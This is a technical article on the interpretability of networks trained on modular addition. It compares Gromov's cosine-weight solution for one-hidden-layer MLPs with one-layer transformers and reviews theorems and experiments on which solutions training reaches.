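# Do solutions found in one-hidden-layer networks describe one-layer transformers? The case of modular arithmetic

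## The task, the two architectures and how their weights line up

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus p. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer c is the remainder of a + b divided by p. On a clock, for example, p = 12 and 8 + 6 gives 2. With p = 113, a common choice in research, 100 + 20 gives 7.

Modular arithmetic is a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers can list every possible input with its correct answer and inspect every weight of a network that solves the task. Most of the work concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer and the one-layer transformer. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for the MLP's weights, the periodic solution, in which every weight is the value of a cosine. A transformer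 has more matrices than an MLP, so researchers must choose which of them, or which products of them, to compare with the MLP's weights before they can test whether the formula fits.

### Inputs, training pairs and grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, treated an operation such as addition modulo p as a table with p rows and p columns. They trained a network on some of the entries and tested it on the rest, which they compared to solving a sudoku. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, usually a one-hot code, which is a list of p values that are all 0 except for a 1 in that number's place. This code puts 5 no closer to 6 than to 60, so any order among the numbers has to come from the training examples. The table also fits more than one order. If p is prime, doubling every number modulo p, inputs and answers alike, gives the same addition table with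 its rows and columns shuffled.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives 113² = 12,769 pairs. They trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on the rest. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used p = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs, and trained on 80% of them.

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues introduced the term with the example of a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million steps to do the same on the held-out ones.

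### The MLP

Gromov's network takes the two one-hot codes stacked into one list of 2p values, passes them to N hidden neurons, and ends in p outputs. Since a one-hot code picks out a single weight, the preactivation of neuron i (its value before the nonlinear function) is a sum of two table look-ups:

hᵢ(a, b) = Uᵢ(a) + Vᵢ(b)

Uᵢ and Vᵢ are the neuron's input weights, p numbers each. A nonlinear function then turns the preactivation into the activation. Gromov squares it, which makes the algebra exact. Most other work uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest alone. Each neuron also has p output weights Wᵢ(c), and the logit, or score, for a candidate answer c is

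logit(c) = Σᵢ Wᵢ(c) · ReLU(hᵢ(a, b))

The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit. Without biases, the network consists of 3Np numbers, three tables of length p for each of its N neurons.

Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, used a variant with p = 67, 24 neurons and the same input table for both numbers, so Uᵢ = Vᵢ and the network has 3,216 weights. They also built that table as the product of two matrices, an embedding that assigns a vector to each number and a projection from those vectors to the neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) allows either one-hot codes or a trainable embedding as input.

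The papers count layers differently. Gromov and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* use "two-layer" for a network with one hidden layer, because it has two layers of weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) calls this design a "2L-MLP", and Pearce and colleagues call it a "one-layer MLP". In a transformer, a layer is a whole block of attention plus MLP. Power and colleagues' two-layer transformer therefore has two attention steps and two hidden layers of neurons, compared with one hidden layer and no attention in Gromov's two-layer network.

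### The one-layer transformer

Most later work follows Nanda and colleagues. Their transformer takes three tokens as input, "a", "b" and "=", and outputs its answer at the "=" position.

1. The embedding matrix W_E assigns each token a vector of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second vector that marks the token's position.
2. In the attention layer, four heads work side by side. At the "=" position each head gives the three tokens weights that sum to one, takes the weighted average of their vectors, and multiplies it by a value matrix W_V (down to 32 numbers) and an output matrix W_O (back up to 128). The network adds the results to the vector already at "=".
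3. The MLP multiplies that vector by W_in to get 512 preactivations, applies ReLU, and multiplies by W_out to return to 128 numbers, which the network again adds to the vector.
4. The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into 113 logits.

Each part of the network adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in ordinary language models, so the network's only nonlinear operations are the computation of the attention weights and ReLU.

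Details vary between studies. Zhong and colleagues mostly fed in two tokens, without "=", and read the answer at the position of b. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) still uses the original sizes, analysing 500 publicly released checkpoints of a transformer with p = 113, width 128, four heads and 512 neurons.

### Frequency and phase

Both designs contain tables of p numbers, one entry for each possible input or answer. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites such a table as a sum of waves. For odd p, any table f can take the form

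f(x) = A₀ + Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πkx/p + φₖ), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2

The frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave completes as x goes through the p inputs once. The phase φₖ is how far the wave is shifted, and the amplitude Aₖ is its height. With p = 7, frequency 2 and phase 0, the wave takes the values 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90 and −0.22. Frequency 5 gives the same seven values because, on whole numbers, a wave of frequency p − k is the same as one of frequency k with the sign of the phase reversed. So p = 113 has only 56 distinct frequencies, and p = 59 has 29.

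The Fourier transform turns p numbers into p other numbers without losing information. These are one constant, plus an amplitude and a phase for each frequency. A table of random numbers can also be written this way, with its amplitude spread over all frequencies. Saying that a neuron "is a wave" means that one frequency accounts for nearly all the variation in its table.

### The composed weights

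Take the transformer at the "=" position and follow the number a to a single neuron. The embedding turns a into column a of W_E. Head j multiplies that column by its value and output matrices and by the weight αⱼ that it puts on a. Neuron i then takes the dot product with its own row of W_in. Apart from αⱼ, every step is a multiplication by a fixed matrix, so the steps collapse into one table:

gᵢⱼ(t) = (row i of W_in) · W_Oʲ · W_Vʲ · (column t of W_E)

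For each neuron and head this is a list of p numbers, one for every value t that the token can have. The number b goes through the same matrices with its own attention weight βⱼ. Adding up the heads gives the preactivation:

hᵢ(a, b) = Σⱼ [αⱼ gᵢⱼ(a) + βⱼ gᵢⱼ(b)] + cᵢ

The last term, cᵢ, contains everything that does not depend on the input numbers: the position vectors, the fixed vector for "=", and any bias.

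Now suppose that every head always puts the same weight, one half, on each of the two numbers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied transformers of this kind. The attention weights drop out as variables, the heads' tables add up to a single table gᵢ, and the preactivation becomes

hᵢ(a, b) = ½ gᵢ(a) + ½ gᵢ(b) + cᵢ

This is the MLP's preactivation with Uᵢ = Vᵢ = ½ gᵢ and a bias. The transformer is then an MLP acting on the sum of two embeddings from one shared table.

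The output side is simpler. After ReLU, the activations pass through W_out and then W_U with no nonlinearity in between, so only the product of the two matrices matters. Nanda and colleagues call this product the neuron-logit map, W_L = W_U · W_out. It has 113 rows and 512 columns, and column i holds neuron i's weight for each candidate answer, as Wᵢ(c) does in the MLP. W_L leaves out one path, because the vector at "=" also reaches the unembedding directly, bypassing the neurons. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, deleting that path left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, which was still so low that they ignored the path. Yip and colleagues trained 151 constant-attention networks and found that the path mostly accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the logits.

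The width of the residual stream does not limit the rank of either composed matrix on its own. Each has 113 columns, so its rank is at most 113, and the stream has 128 dimensions.

### Shared tables and separate tables

Even with constant attention, the transformer's exact counterpart is a restricted MLP, one with a single input table per neuron for both numbers. The restriction has consequences when the tables are waves. Write θ for 2πk/p. If neuron i has frequency k and phase φ, its preactivation is proportional to

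cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ) = 2 cos(θ(a − b)/2) · cos(θ(a + b)/2 + φ)

The factor containing a − b does not depend on φ, so it is the same for all neurons of that frequency. When it is close to zero for a pair (a, b), all of these neurons are nearly inactive. In Gromov's formula, the phases φ for a and ψ for b are drawn independently, so the factor becomes cos(θ(a − b)/2 + (φ − ψ)/2). It is then zero at different pairs for different neurons, so some neurons can respond to pairs where others are nearly inactive.

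Omitting "=" also changes how the weights line up. In Zhong and colleagues' two-token design, the answer is read at b's own position, so b reaches the neurons both through attention, as a does, and directly. They point out that their constant-attention transformer is still an MLP, but b has a different table from a. In their analysis, they dropped the direct paths to recover the purely symmetric form. When they added an "=" token in their experiments, the results were very similar.

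Whether shared tables matter in practice depends on more than which functions a network can express. Zhong and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks that added the two embeddings and others that concatenated them, and the two groups behaved very differently. They then gave the adding networks a separate embedding table for each of the two inputs. With embeddings and a hidden layer both 256 wide and p = 59, these networks can compute anything the concatenating networks can, but they still behaved like the adding networks with a shared table.

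### What the correspondence leaves out

Individual transformer matrices have no unique counterpart in the MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observes that the residual stream has no privileged basis: one can rotate it and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the network's behaviour. Such a rotation changes the entries of W_E and W_in but not the tables gᵢⱼ or the neuron-logit map, so an entry-by-entry comparison of W_E with an MLP's input weights is meaningless. Researchers can still compare properties of W_E that rotation preserves, such as its total amplitude at each frequency. A general rotation of the hidden neurons, however, would change what the network computes, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

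Comparing only the product also leaves out how training reached it. Weight decay, the pressure towards small weights that most of these experiments apply, acts on the separate factors in a transformer and directly on the input table in a plain MLP. Pearce and colleagues found that their ReLU network failed to generalise when they trained its input and output tables directly, even with weight decay. At least one of the two had to be a product of matrices. Gromov's network generalised with directly trained tables and no weight decay, but it used a different loss function and separate tables for a and b, so the results do not conflict. They show that two networks able to compute the same functions need not learn the same weights.

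Learned attention is the most serious gap, because αⱼ and βⱼ then depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues worked out how. In their network the weight that "=" puts on itself is negligible, between 0.1% and 0.4% on average, so each head divides its attention between a and b. The score that decides the split is again a table look-up, with one table Cⱼ per head, and the weight on a is

αⱼ = σ(Cⱼ(a) − Cⱼ(b)), with βⱼ = 1 − αⱼ

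where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Let δⱼ stand for αⱼ − ½, the departure from an even split. Head j's contribution to the preactivation is then

½ [gᵢⱼ(a) + gᵢⱼ(b)] + δⱼ(a, b) · [gᵢⱼ(a) − gᵢⱼ(b)]

The first half is the MLP. The second multiplies a quantity that depends on both inputs by another that depends on both inputs, and in general no choice of Uᵢ and Vᵢ can reproduce it. (Under learned attention the position vectors inside cᵢ also shift a little with the split.)

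The departures are large in Nanda and colleagues' network, where score differences from about −5 to 5 move the attention weight on a from under 1% to over 99%. Large departures in single heads need not have a large effect on a neuron, because opposite departures in two heads with similar tables cancel. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that in MLPs and in transformers with either constant or learned attention, first-layer neurons are close to simple neurons, whose preactivation is one cosine in a plus one cosine in b at the same frequency. The product term must therefore be fairly small in these networks, but the algebra alone does not guarantee this for any other network.

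### Levels at which two networks can agree

"The same solution" can therefore mean several things, and much of the disagreement in this literature is about which meaning an author intends.

| Level | What one compares | What can differ all the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each matrix, entry by entry | Nothing |
| Composed weights | The tables gᵢⱼ and the neuron-logit map | The basis of the residual stream; attention scores |
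| Preactivations and activations | Each neuron's value on all p² pairs | How attention and tables combine to produce it |
| Geometry of representations | The shape that the embeddings or activation vectors form | Which neurons carry the shape; what later steps do with it |
| Logits | The p scores for each pair | Everything inside the network |
| Algorithm | The sequence of mathematical steps | Frequencies, phases, number of neurons |

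Two MLPs with equal weights have equal activations and equal logits, so agreement at a detailed level carries over to the coarser ones. With learned attention, this already fails at the second row. Two transformers can have identical tables gᵢⱼ and neuron-logit maps but compute different preactivations, because the scores Cⱼ come from other matrices.

The reverse inference almost always fails, including for frequencies, the property that papers report most often. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that the input weights of trained ReLU MLPs are closer to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, than to cosines. A Fourier transform can give the same dominant frequency and phase for a square wave and a cosine, even though the weights differ at most inputs.

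It is hard to tell from a network's embeddings how its later layers compute the answer. Zhong and colleagues trained one transformer with constant attention and one with learned attention, and both arranged their embeddings in circles. The logit of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network but not in the other. They concluded that the constant-attention network averages two points on the circle and corrects the result, an algorithm they named Pizza, while the other network adds angles, which they called Clock.

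Logits alone can also suggest the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues identified one constant-attention transformer as a Pizza network, yet the Clock formula fitted its logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. They traced the difference to weaker waves, at twice each neuron's main frequency, that make up for Pizza's weak spots.

Agreement on the algorithm is the loosest kind, because two networks can run the same algorithm without having matching weights. Pearce and colleagues placed the numbers on a circle by hand and trained only the remaining 20 parameters, which gave a five-neuron network with perfect accuracy at a single frequency. They judged that their 24-neuron network, trained from scratch and using four frequencies, runs the same algorithm. The weights of these two networks cannot be matched one to one, since one network has nearly five times as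 many neurons as the other. Even transformers of identical design do not match in this way. Nanda and colleagues trained five from different random starting points and found different frequencies in each. A fair comparison between an MLP and a transformer has to allow at least as much variation as exists between two transformers, so it cannot require the same frequencies or the same order of neurons.

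## A formula for the weights of an MLP that adds modulo p

Gromov's periodic solution allows this kind of variation. It fixes the shape of each neuron's three weight tables and one relation between their phases, but the phases are otherwise random. One can test the solution without training a network, by writing down the weights and working out the logits with school trigonometry.

### The weights

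Neuron i has a frequency kᵢ, and θᵢ stands for 2πkᵢ/p. In the solution that Gromov proposed, its weights are

Uᵢ(a) = cos(θᵢa + φᵢ)

Vᵢ(b) = cos(θᵢb + ψᵢ)

Wᵢ(c) = cos(θᵢc + φᵢ + ψᵢ)

The input phases φᵢ and ψᵢ are independent random angles, uniform over the full circle, and the output phase is their sum. Neuron i has frequency i modulo p. The modulus p need not be prime.

The solution depends on the relation between the phases. If the output phase were independent of the two input phases, the logits would be noise however wide the network was.

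### From the weights to the logits

Take one neuron, drop the index i, and write A for θa + φ and B for θb + ψ. The preactivation is cos A + cos B, which Gromov's network squares:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The fourth term depends on a and b only through their sum. Neither input table contains such a term, and a network without a nonlinear function could not produce one.

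The neuron then multiplies this square by its output weight for c. The constant 1 yields one wave, and each of the other four terms yields two, because cos X · cos Y = ½ cos(X − Y) + ½ cos(X + Y).

| Term in the square | Waves after multiplying by the output weight | Phase that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | height 1, in c | φ + ψ |
| ½ cos 2A | height ¼, in 2a − c | φ − ψ |
| | height ¼, in 2a + c | 3φ + ψ |
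| ½ cos 2B | height ¼, in 2b − c | ψ − φ |
| | height ¼, in 2b + c | φ + 3ψ |
| cos(A + B) | **height ½, in a + b − c** | **none** |
| | height ½, in a + b + c | 2φ + 2ψ |
| cos(A − B) | height ½, in a − b − c | −2ψ |
| | height ½, in a − b + c | 2φ |

Eight of the nine waves keep a random phase. In the ninth, ½ cos(θ(a + b − c)), the output phase cancels the two input phases. This wave peaks when c equals a + b modulo p, whatever the neuron's frequency. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) restates the derivation and also identifies this as the only term without an added phase.

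Summing N neurons gives N/2 from their phase-free waves at the correct answer, where every wave peaks. At a wrong answer, waves of different frequencies take different values, and over a complete set of frequencies from 0 to p − 1 they sum to exactly zero. The logits therefore approach a single spike at the correct answer. This is also the target in Gromov's training set-up, where the loss compares the logits with a list that has a 1 in the correct place and 0 elsewhere.

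### Why the other waves cancel

For fixed a, b and c, each of the other eight waves is the cosine of a random angle, so it averages zero. The typical size of a sum of N such terms grows only like √N. At the correct answer, one neuron's random waves have a combined standard deviation of about 1, twice the useful contribution of 0.5, so a single neuron barely helps identify the answer. With 100 neurons, the useful part is 50 and the noise is about 10; with 10,000 neurons, the useful part is 5,000 and the noise is about 100.

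Extra width gives the network more copies of the same features rather than new ones. For p = 113, 512 neurons spread over the 56 frequencies give about nine neurons per frequency. These copies differ in their phases, which makes the noise cancel. Gromov calls this redundancy.

Random phases use more neurons than necessary to cancel noise, and trained networks reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula does. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves that the cancellation can be exact at finite width. The proof requires the same number of neurons at every frequency, equal weight scales, and balanced phases. The phases at a frequency are balanced if, when each is doubled and marked as a point on a circle, the points average to the centre, and the same holds when each is multiplied by four instead. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° meet this condition.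 With three such neurons at each frequency, 168 neurons are enough to remove every random term for p = 113.

That proof uses one input table for both numbers, as a constant-attention transformer does, which makes the logits less clean. Setting ψ = φ in the table above removes the phase from the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c as well, so averaging does not cancel them. They produce false peaks at the answers 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. The correct answer still has the highest logit, so the formula also works with a shared table. If a = b, all three peaks fall on the same answer and its lead is larger.

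### Why one frequency leaves so little room

Suppose that the random waves have cancelled and only the phase-free ones remain. With p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the sum is 7 and the correct answer is 2. There are two distinct frequencies. Leaving out the common factor ½, the scores are cos(2πk(7 − c)/5) for each frequency k:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
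| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone picks the right answer, with a runner-up at 0.31. But the two frequencies have different runners-up. Answers 1 and 3 come close at frequency 1 and score badly at frequency 2, so adding the columns widens the lead from 0.69 to 2.5. (The wrong answers score −0.5 instead of zero because the table omits frequency 0, which adds the same amount to every candidate.)

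The same thing happens for any odd p. With all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, the correct answer scores (p − 1)/2, which is 56 for p = 113, and every other answer scores −0.5.

A single frequency does far worse at this size. The 113 candidates lie on one circle, only about 3.2 degrees apart, and a cosine is nearly flat at its peak. The runner-up therefore scores cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, about 0.0015 below the correct answer. Using frequencies 1 and 11 together widens the gap to about 0.16, over a hundred times as much.

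A gap of 0.0015 still gives the right answer if nothing disturbs it, and Pearce and colleagues' five-neuron network had perfect accuracy with one frequency. But cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for these tasks, falls only as the correct answer's probability rises, and a high probability requires a large gap between logits. With one frequency, the network would need very large weights to produce that gap, and weight decay penalises large weights.

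*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* measured how the cross-entropy loss depends on the number of frequencies and the range of phases in hand-built networks with p = 23, 128 neurons and a fixed weight scale. With phases spread over the full circle, the loss was 1.64 for one frequency, 0.60 for two, 0.029 for four, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for eight and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all 11. Narrowing the phases to a fifth of the circle, with all frequencies present, raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 a network would get by giving all 23 answers the same probability.

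If p is not prime, some frequencies cannot determine the answer on their own. With p = 12, for example, a wave of frequency 3 has the same value at 0, 4 and 8, so neurons at that frequency cannot distinguish those answers, though the full set of frequencies can.

### Functions other than addition

The derivation never uses the fact that the inputs are a and b themselves. Gromov points out that one can replace them with any functions f₁(a) and f₂(b), which gives the input weights

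Uᵢ(a) = cos(θᵢ f₁(a) + φᵢ) and Vᵢ(b) = cos(θᵢ f₂(b) + ψᵢ)

The output weights stay the same, and the network computes f₁(a) + f₂(b) modulo p. For a² + b², for example, each input table is a cosine evaluated at the square of the input, so it may look irregular as a function of the input itself.

The network can also compute F(a + b) for an invertible function F, by evaluating the output wave at F⁻¹(c) instead of c. This only partly works if F is not invertible. For (a + b)², most answers that occur have two square roots modulo an odd prime, but the output weights can use only one, so Gromov's hand-built network was right about half the time.

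Most tables of answers don't have the form F(f₁(a) + f₂(b)) with F invertible. For p = 5, at most 1.2 billion of the 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) possible tables have this form. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later gave one that uses discrete logarithms to turn products into sums.

### Replacing the square with ReLU

Transformers in this literature mostly use ReLU, so the formula would be of limited interest if it worked only with squared activations. Gromov tried the same weights with other activations and found that they still worked in wider networks, but did not prove it. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, needed a very large width.

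*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* have since proved the ReLU case. Because φ and ψ are random, A and B are independent random angles, and one can average a neuron's contribution over all of them. With ReLU the average is

(4/3π²) · cos(θ(a + b − c)) ≈ 0.135 · cos(θ(a + b − c))

With squaring, it is 0.5 times the same cosine. ReLU therefore produces the same useful cosine with a smaller amplitude, and by the law of large numbers, the average over many neurons comes close to it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains why the two functions are interchangeable here. ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term cancels when the phases are balanced, and |x|, like x², does not depend on the sign of the preactivation.

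*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* also measured how much extra width the change requires. It built networks for p = 97 directly from the formula and averaged their accuracy over 40 random draws of the phases. A third design kept ReLU and the cosine output weights but used square waves for the inputs.

| Neurons | Square activation, cosine inputs | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square-wave inputs |
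|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% | 19.4% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% | 44.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| 384 | 100% | 99.87% | 99.92% |

A ReLU network needs roughly three times as many neurons as a squaring network for similar accuracy, and the noise calculation predicts about that factor. At the correct answer, one ReLU neuron's average contribution is 0.28 times its standard deviation, compared with 0.49 for a squaring neuron. When contributions are summed over neurons, this ratio grows with the square root of the width, so a ReLU network needs (0.49/0.28)² ≈ 3 times the width to reach the same ratio.

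The proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* covers any choice of nonzero frequencies when p is an odd prime, including a single frequency for all neurons. This generality makes its width guarantee very loose. The bound on the probability of error depends on the small gap 1 − cos(2π/p). For p = 113, the bound drops below 1 only at about nine billion neurons, while networks with a full set of frequencies need only hundreds.

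The last column of the table is relevant to the comparison with transformers. Cosine inputs did better with squaring, but square-wave inputs did better with ReLU at every width tested, so the cosine formula is not the best one even for hand-built ReLU networks.

### Sine activations

A different activation can remove the noise entirely. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, showed that two neurons are enough if the activation is a sine. Let θ be 2π/p. For two inputs without a bias, both numbers use the same input table, with weight θt for the number t in one neuron and θt + π/4 in the other. The preactivations are then θ(a + b) and θ(a + b) + π/2, and the activations are

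sin(θ(a + b)) and cos(θ(a + b))

With output weights sin(θc) and cos(θc), the logit is

sin(θc) · sin(θ(a + b)) + cos(θc) · cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θ(a + b − c))

This is the phase-free wave with no other terms. For p = 5, it gives the frequency 1 column of the earlier table. The addition is exact, but the margin is 1 − cos(2π/p), which is again only 0.0015 for p = 113.

The input weights in this solution increase linearly with t, up to whole turns of the circle, and the wave comes from the activation, not the weights. Modular addition therefore does not itself require periodic input weights, which are a feature of solutions for particular activations.

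With a bias in the hidden layer, the same two-neuron design works for any number of summands. Huang and Li proved that ReLU networks without biases need at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to add m numbers, so no fixed number of neurons works for every m. This bound is negative for two summands, the case the rest of this literature studies, so it doesn't constrain those networks.

Huang and Li also trained one-layer transformers with a single attention head on sums of three numbers modulo 97. They varied only the activation in the MLP part, which had 1,024 neurons, and trained on 4,000 to 24,000 of the roughly 913,000 possible triples. Transformers with sine activations reached high test accuracy with substantially fewer examples than those with ReLU or GELU, which remained notably less accurate with moderate amounts of data. Sine had the same advantage in the MLP experiments, so the choice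 of activation affects accuracy similarly in both architectures. This does not show that a transformer with 1,024 sine neurons uses the two-neuron solution.

### Existence and training

These constructions prove that a network with certain weights can add modulo p, but not that training finds those weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* draws this distinction explicitly.

The distinction matters because an exact solution can also be built without waves. In this solution, neuron i applies ReLU to a + b − i, so its input weights are linear in a and b. Combining three neighbouring neurons with output weights 1, −2 and 1 gives a spike at one value of a + b and zero at all others. The logit for c needs two such spikes, at c and c + p, because a + b can be as large as 2p − 2. The network has 2p − 1 neurons, or 225 for p = 113. It adds without error and needs no random phases, and its weights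 look nothing like Gromov's.

Since one-hot inputs carry no information about the order of the numbers, the straight-line solution is as available to an MLP as the periodic one. Any bias toward the periodic solution must come from training, through the loss, the weight decay, the starting weights or the path that gradient descent takes from them. One possible reason is the margin. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem that the largest-margin solutions of a sufficiently wide network with squared activations have exactly this cosine form.

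## Theorems about which solution training reaches

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved the theorem linking large margins to cosines in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They studied an MLP like Gromov's, with squared activations and separate input tables for a and b, and asked why training should reach cosine solutions rather than other exact ones.

They built one such solution, a lookup network with two neurons for each pair of inputs. For the pair (3, 4), both neurons have a weight of 1 for a = 3. For b = 4, one has a weight of 1 and the other −1. All their other input weights are zero. A quarter of the difference between their squares is

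¼[(1 + 1)² − (1 − 1)²] = 1

for this pair and zero for every other pair, and the output weights add that 1 to the logit of the right answer. The network needs 2p² neurons, or 25,538 for p = 113. It can reproduce any table of answers, even a random one, and its weights have the same amplitude at every frequency.

Gromov held that gradient descent reaches the periodic solution in practice, but Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Do You Grok?* that they did not observe this.

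### The largest margin

Morwani and colleagues' theorem is about a network's margin, the smallest gap, over all p² input pairs, between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. Doubling every weight in a squaring MLP without biases multiplies every logit by eight, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same total size. The training loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on that size. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of the network with the lowest training loss approaches the largest possible for a network of its size.

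Morwani and colleagues analyzed such a network for odd prime p, with the full table as the training set and at least 4(p − 1) neurons. They proved that each active neuron has the weights of the periodic solution, with cosines of equal amplitude in all three weight tables, and that each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one neuron. The phases cancel the noise exactly, unlike the random phases in Gromov's formula.

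The proof starts from an easier quantity, the average margin. It compares the correct logit with the average wrong logit, and averages over all pairs. Each neuron makes its own separate contribution:

2/((p − 1)p²) · Σⱼ û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j), over all nonzero frequencies j

Here û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier coefficients of the neuron's two input tables and its output table. Each term multiplies three amplitudes at the same frequency, so the sum is larger when the neuron concentrates its weight on one frequency. If the neuron splits its weight evenly between two frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.83, so the two products add up to 71% of what a single frequency would give.

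The average margin is never smaller than the true margin. The two are equal only if every pair has the same margin and all wrong answers have the same logit. A network with eight suitable neurons at each frequency meets both conditions, so its true margin is also the largest possible. A network that lacks a frequency cannot meet both. In the earlier example with p = 5, a single frequency gave the wrong answers unequal logits.

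The theorem measures the size of the weights by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector, adding the cubes and taking the cube root. Ordinary weight decay adds squares instead. With squares, the average margin would be largest with all the weight in one neuron, but a single squaring neuron gives the same answer for every pair of inputs. The proof therefore does not apply to ordinary weight decay.

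Experiments suggest that the result nearly holds for networks with ReLU and ordinary weight decay. Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons on arithmetic modulo p = 71. With squared activations and the special penalty, each neuron had almost all of its Fourier power at one frequency, and the margin approached the predicted maximum. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency's share of a neuron's Fourier power was around 0.9. In both networks, the neurons were spread about evenly over the frequencies.

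The theorem describes the lowest point of the loss, which gradient descent may not reach. A weaker result is known for networks of this type, and Mohamadi and colleagues also use it. Without a penalty, once the training loss is low enough, the weights tend towards a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may not have the largest margin overall.

### Sums of more than two numbers

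*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers. The MLP raises each preactivation to the power k instead of squaring it, and the penalty uses the power k + 1 instead of the cube, but the loss is still cross-entropy on the full table. If a maximum-margin network has at least 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons, each neuron again has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its k input phases, and all frequencies occur in the network.

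For k = 2, the required width is 4(p − 1) as before, or 448 neurons for p = 113. For the same p, it rises to 1,792 for k = 3 and 7,168 for k = 4. The cosine of a sum of k angles expands into as many as 2^k products, and the construction uses 2^(k−1) neurons for each product. Li and colleagues note that a smaller width may be enough.

An experiment tested the prediction on sums of four numbers modulo 47, with 2,944 neurons and half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. Each trained neuron had almost all its power at one frequency, and together the neurons covered the frequencies nearly evenly.

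Li and colleagues report only measurements for transformers, which the proof does not cover. They trained a one-layer transformer with 160 attention heads on sums of four numbers modulo 31. For each head, they plotted the product of the key and query matrices, which determines the attention scores. These products were shaped like two-dimensional cosines, with waves along both the rows and the columns. The plots were similar for sums of three and five numbers.

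Periodic structure can therefore appear in the attention scores, which have no counterpart in an MLP. The experiment cannot show whether a transformer's neurons follow the MLP formula, because Li and colleagues' equation for this network includes no hidden layer.

They also trained two-layer transformers on sums of k numbers, with k from two to five, and found that grokking became weaker as k increased. To keep the tables similar in size, they reduced the modulus from 97 to 5 as k increased, so both k and the modulus differed between runs.

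### How one frequency takes over a neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, which four researchers at Yale University posted in February 2026, tracks how the weights change during training. The main network has 512 ReLU neurons and p = 23. It has no biases, and each neuron uses the same input table for both numbers. The researchers trained it on all 529 pairs with cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. According to their explainer, these runs used no weight decay.

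After training, each neuron's input and output tables were almost perfect cosines of the same frequency. The output phase was twice the input phase, which is what Gromov's phase relation becomes when a and b share a table. All 11 frequencies occurred, and the neurons had similar amplitudes. Within each frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle and remained balanced when multiplied by two, three or four. Training therefore closely approximated the balanced phases that make the noise cancel in hand-built networks.

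The researchers then replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ and the exponential function. It fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, close to the 4.3% expected from guessing. Both x and x³ change sign when their input does, so their failure fits the earlier explanation of why squaring and ReLU are interchangeable.

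To explain how such weights arise, the researchers analysed a simpler case. The activation function squares its input, the training set is the full table, the loss is cross-entropy without a penalty, the starting weights are very small and random, and training takes infinitely small steps. At first, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. Under these conditions, the neurons change independently of one another, and so do the frequencies within each neuron.

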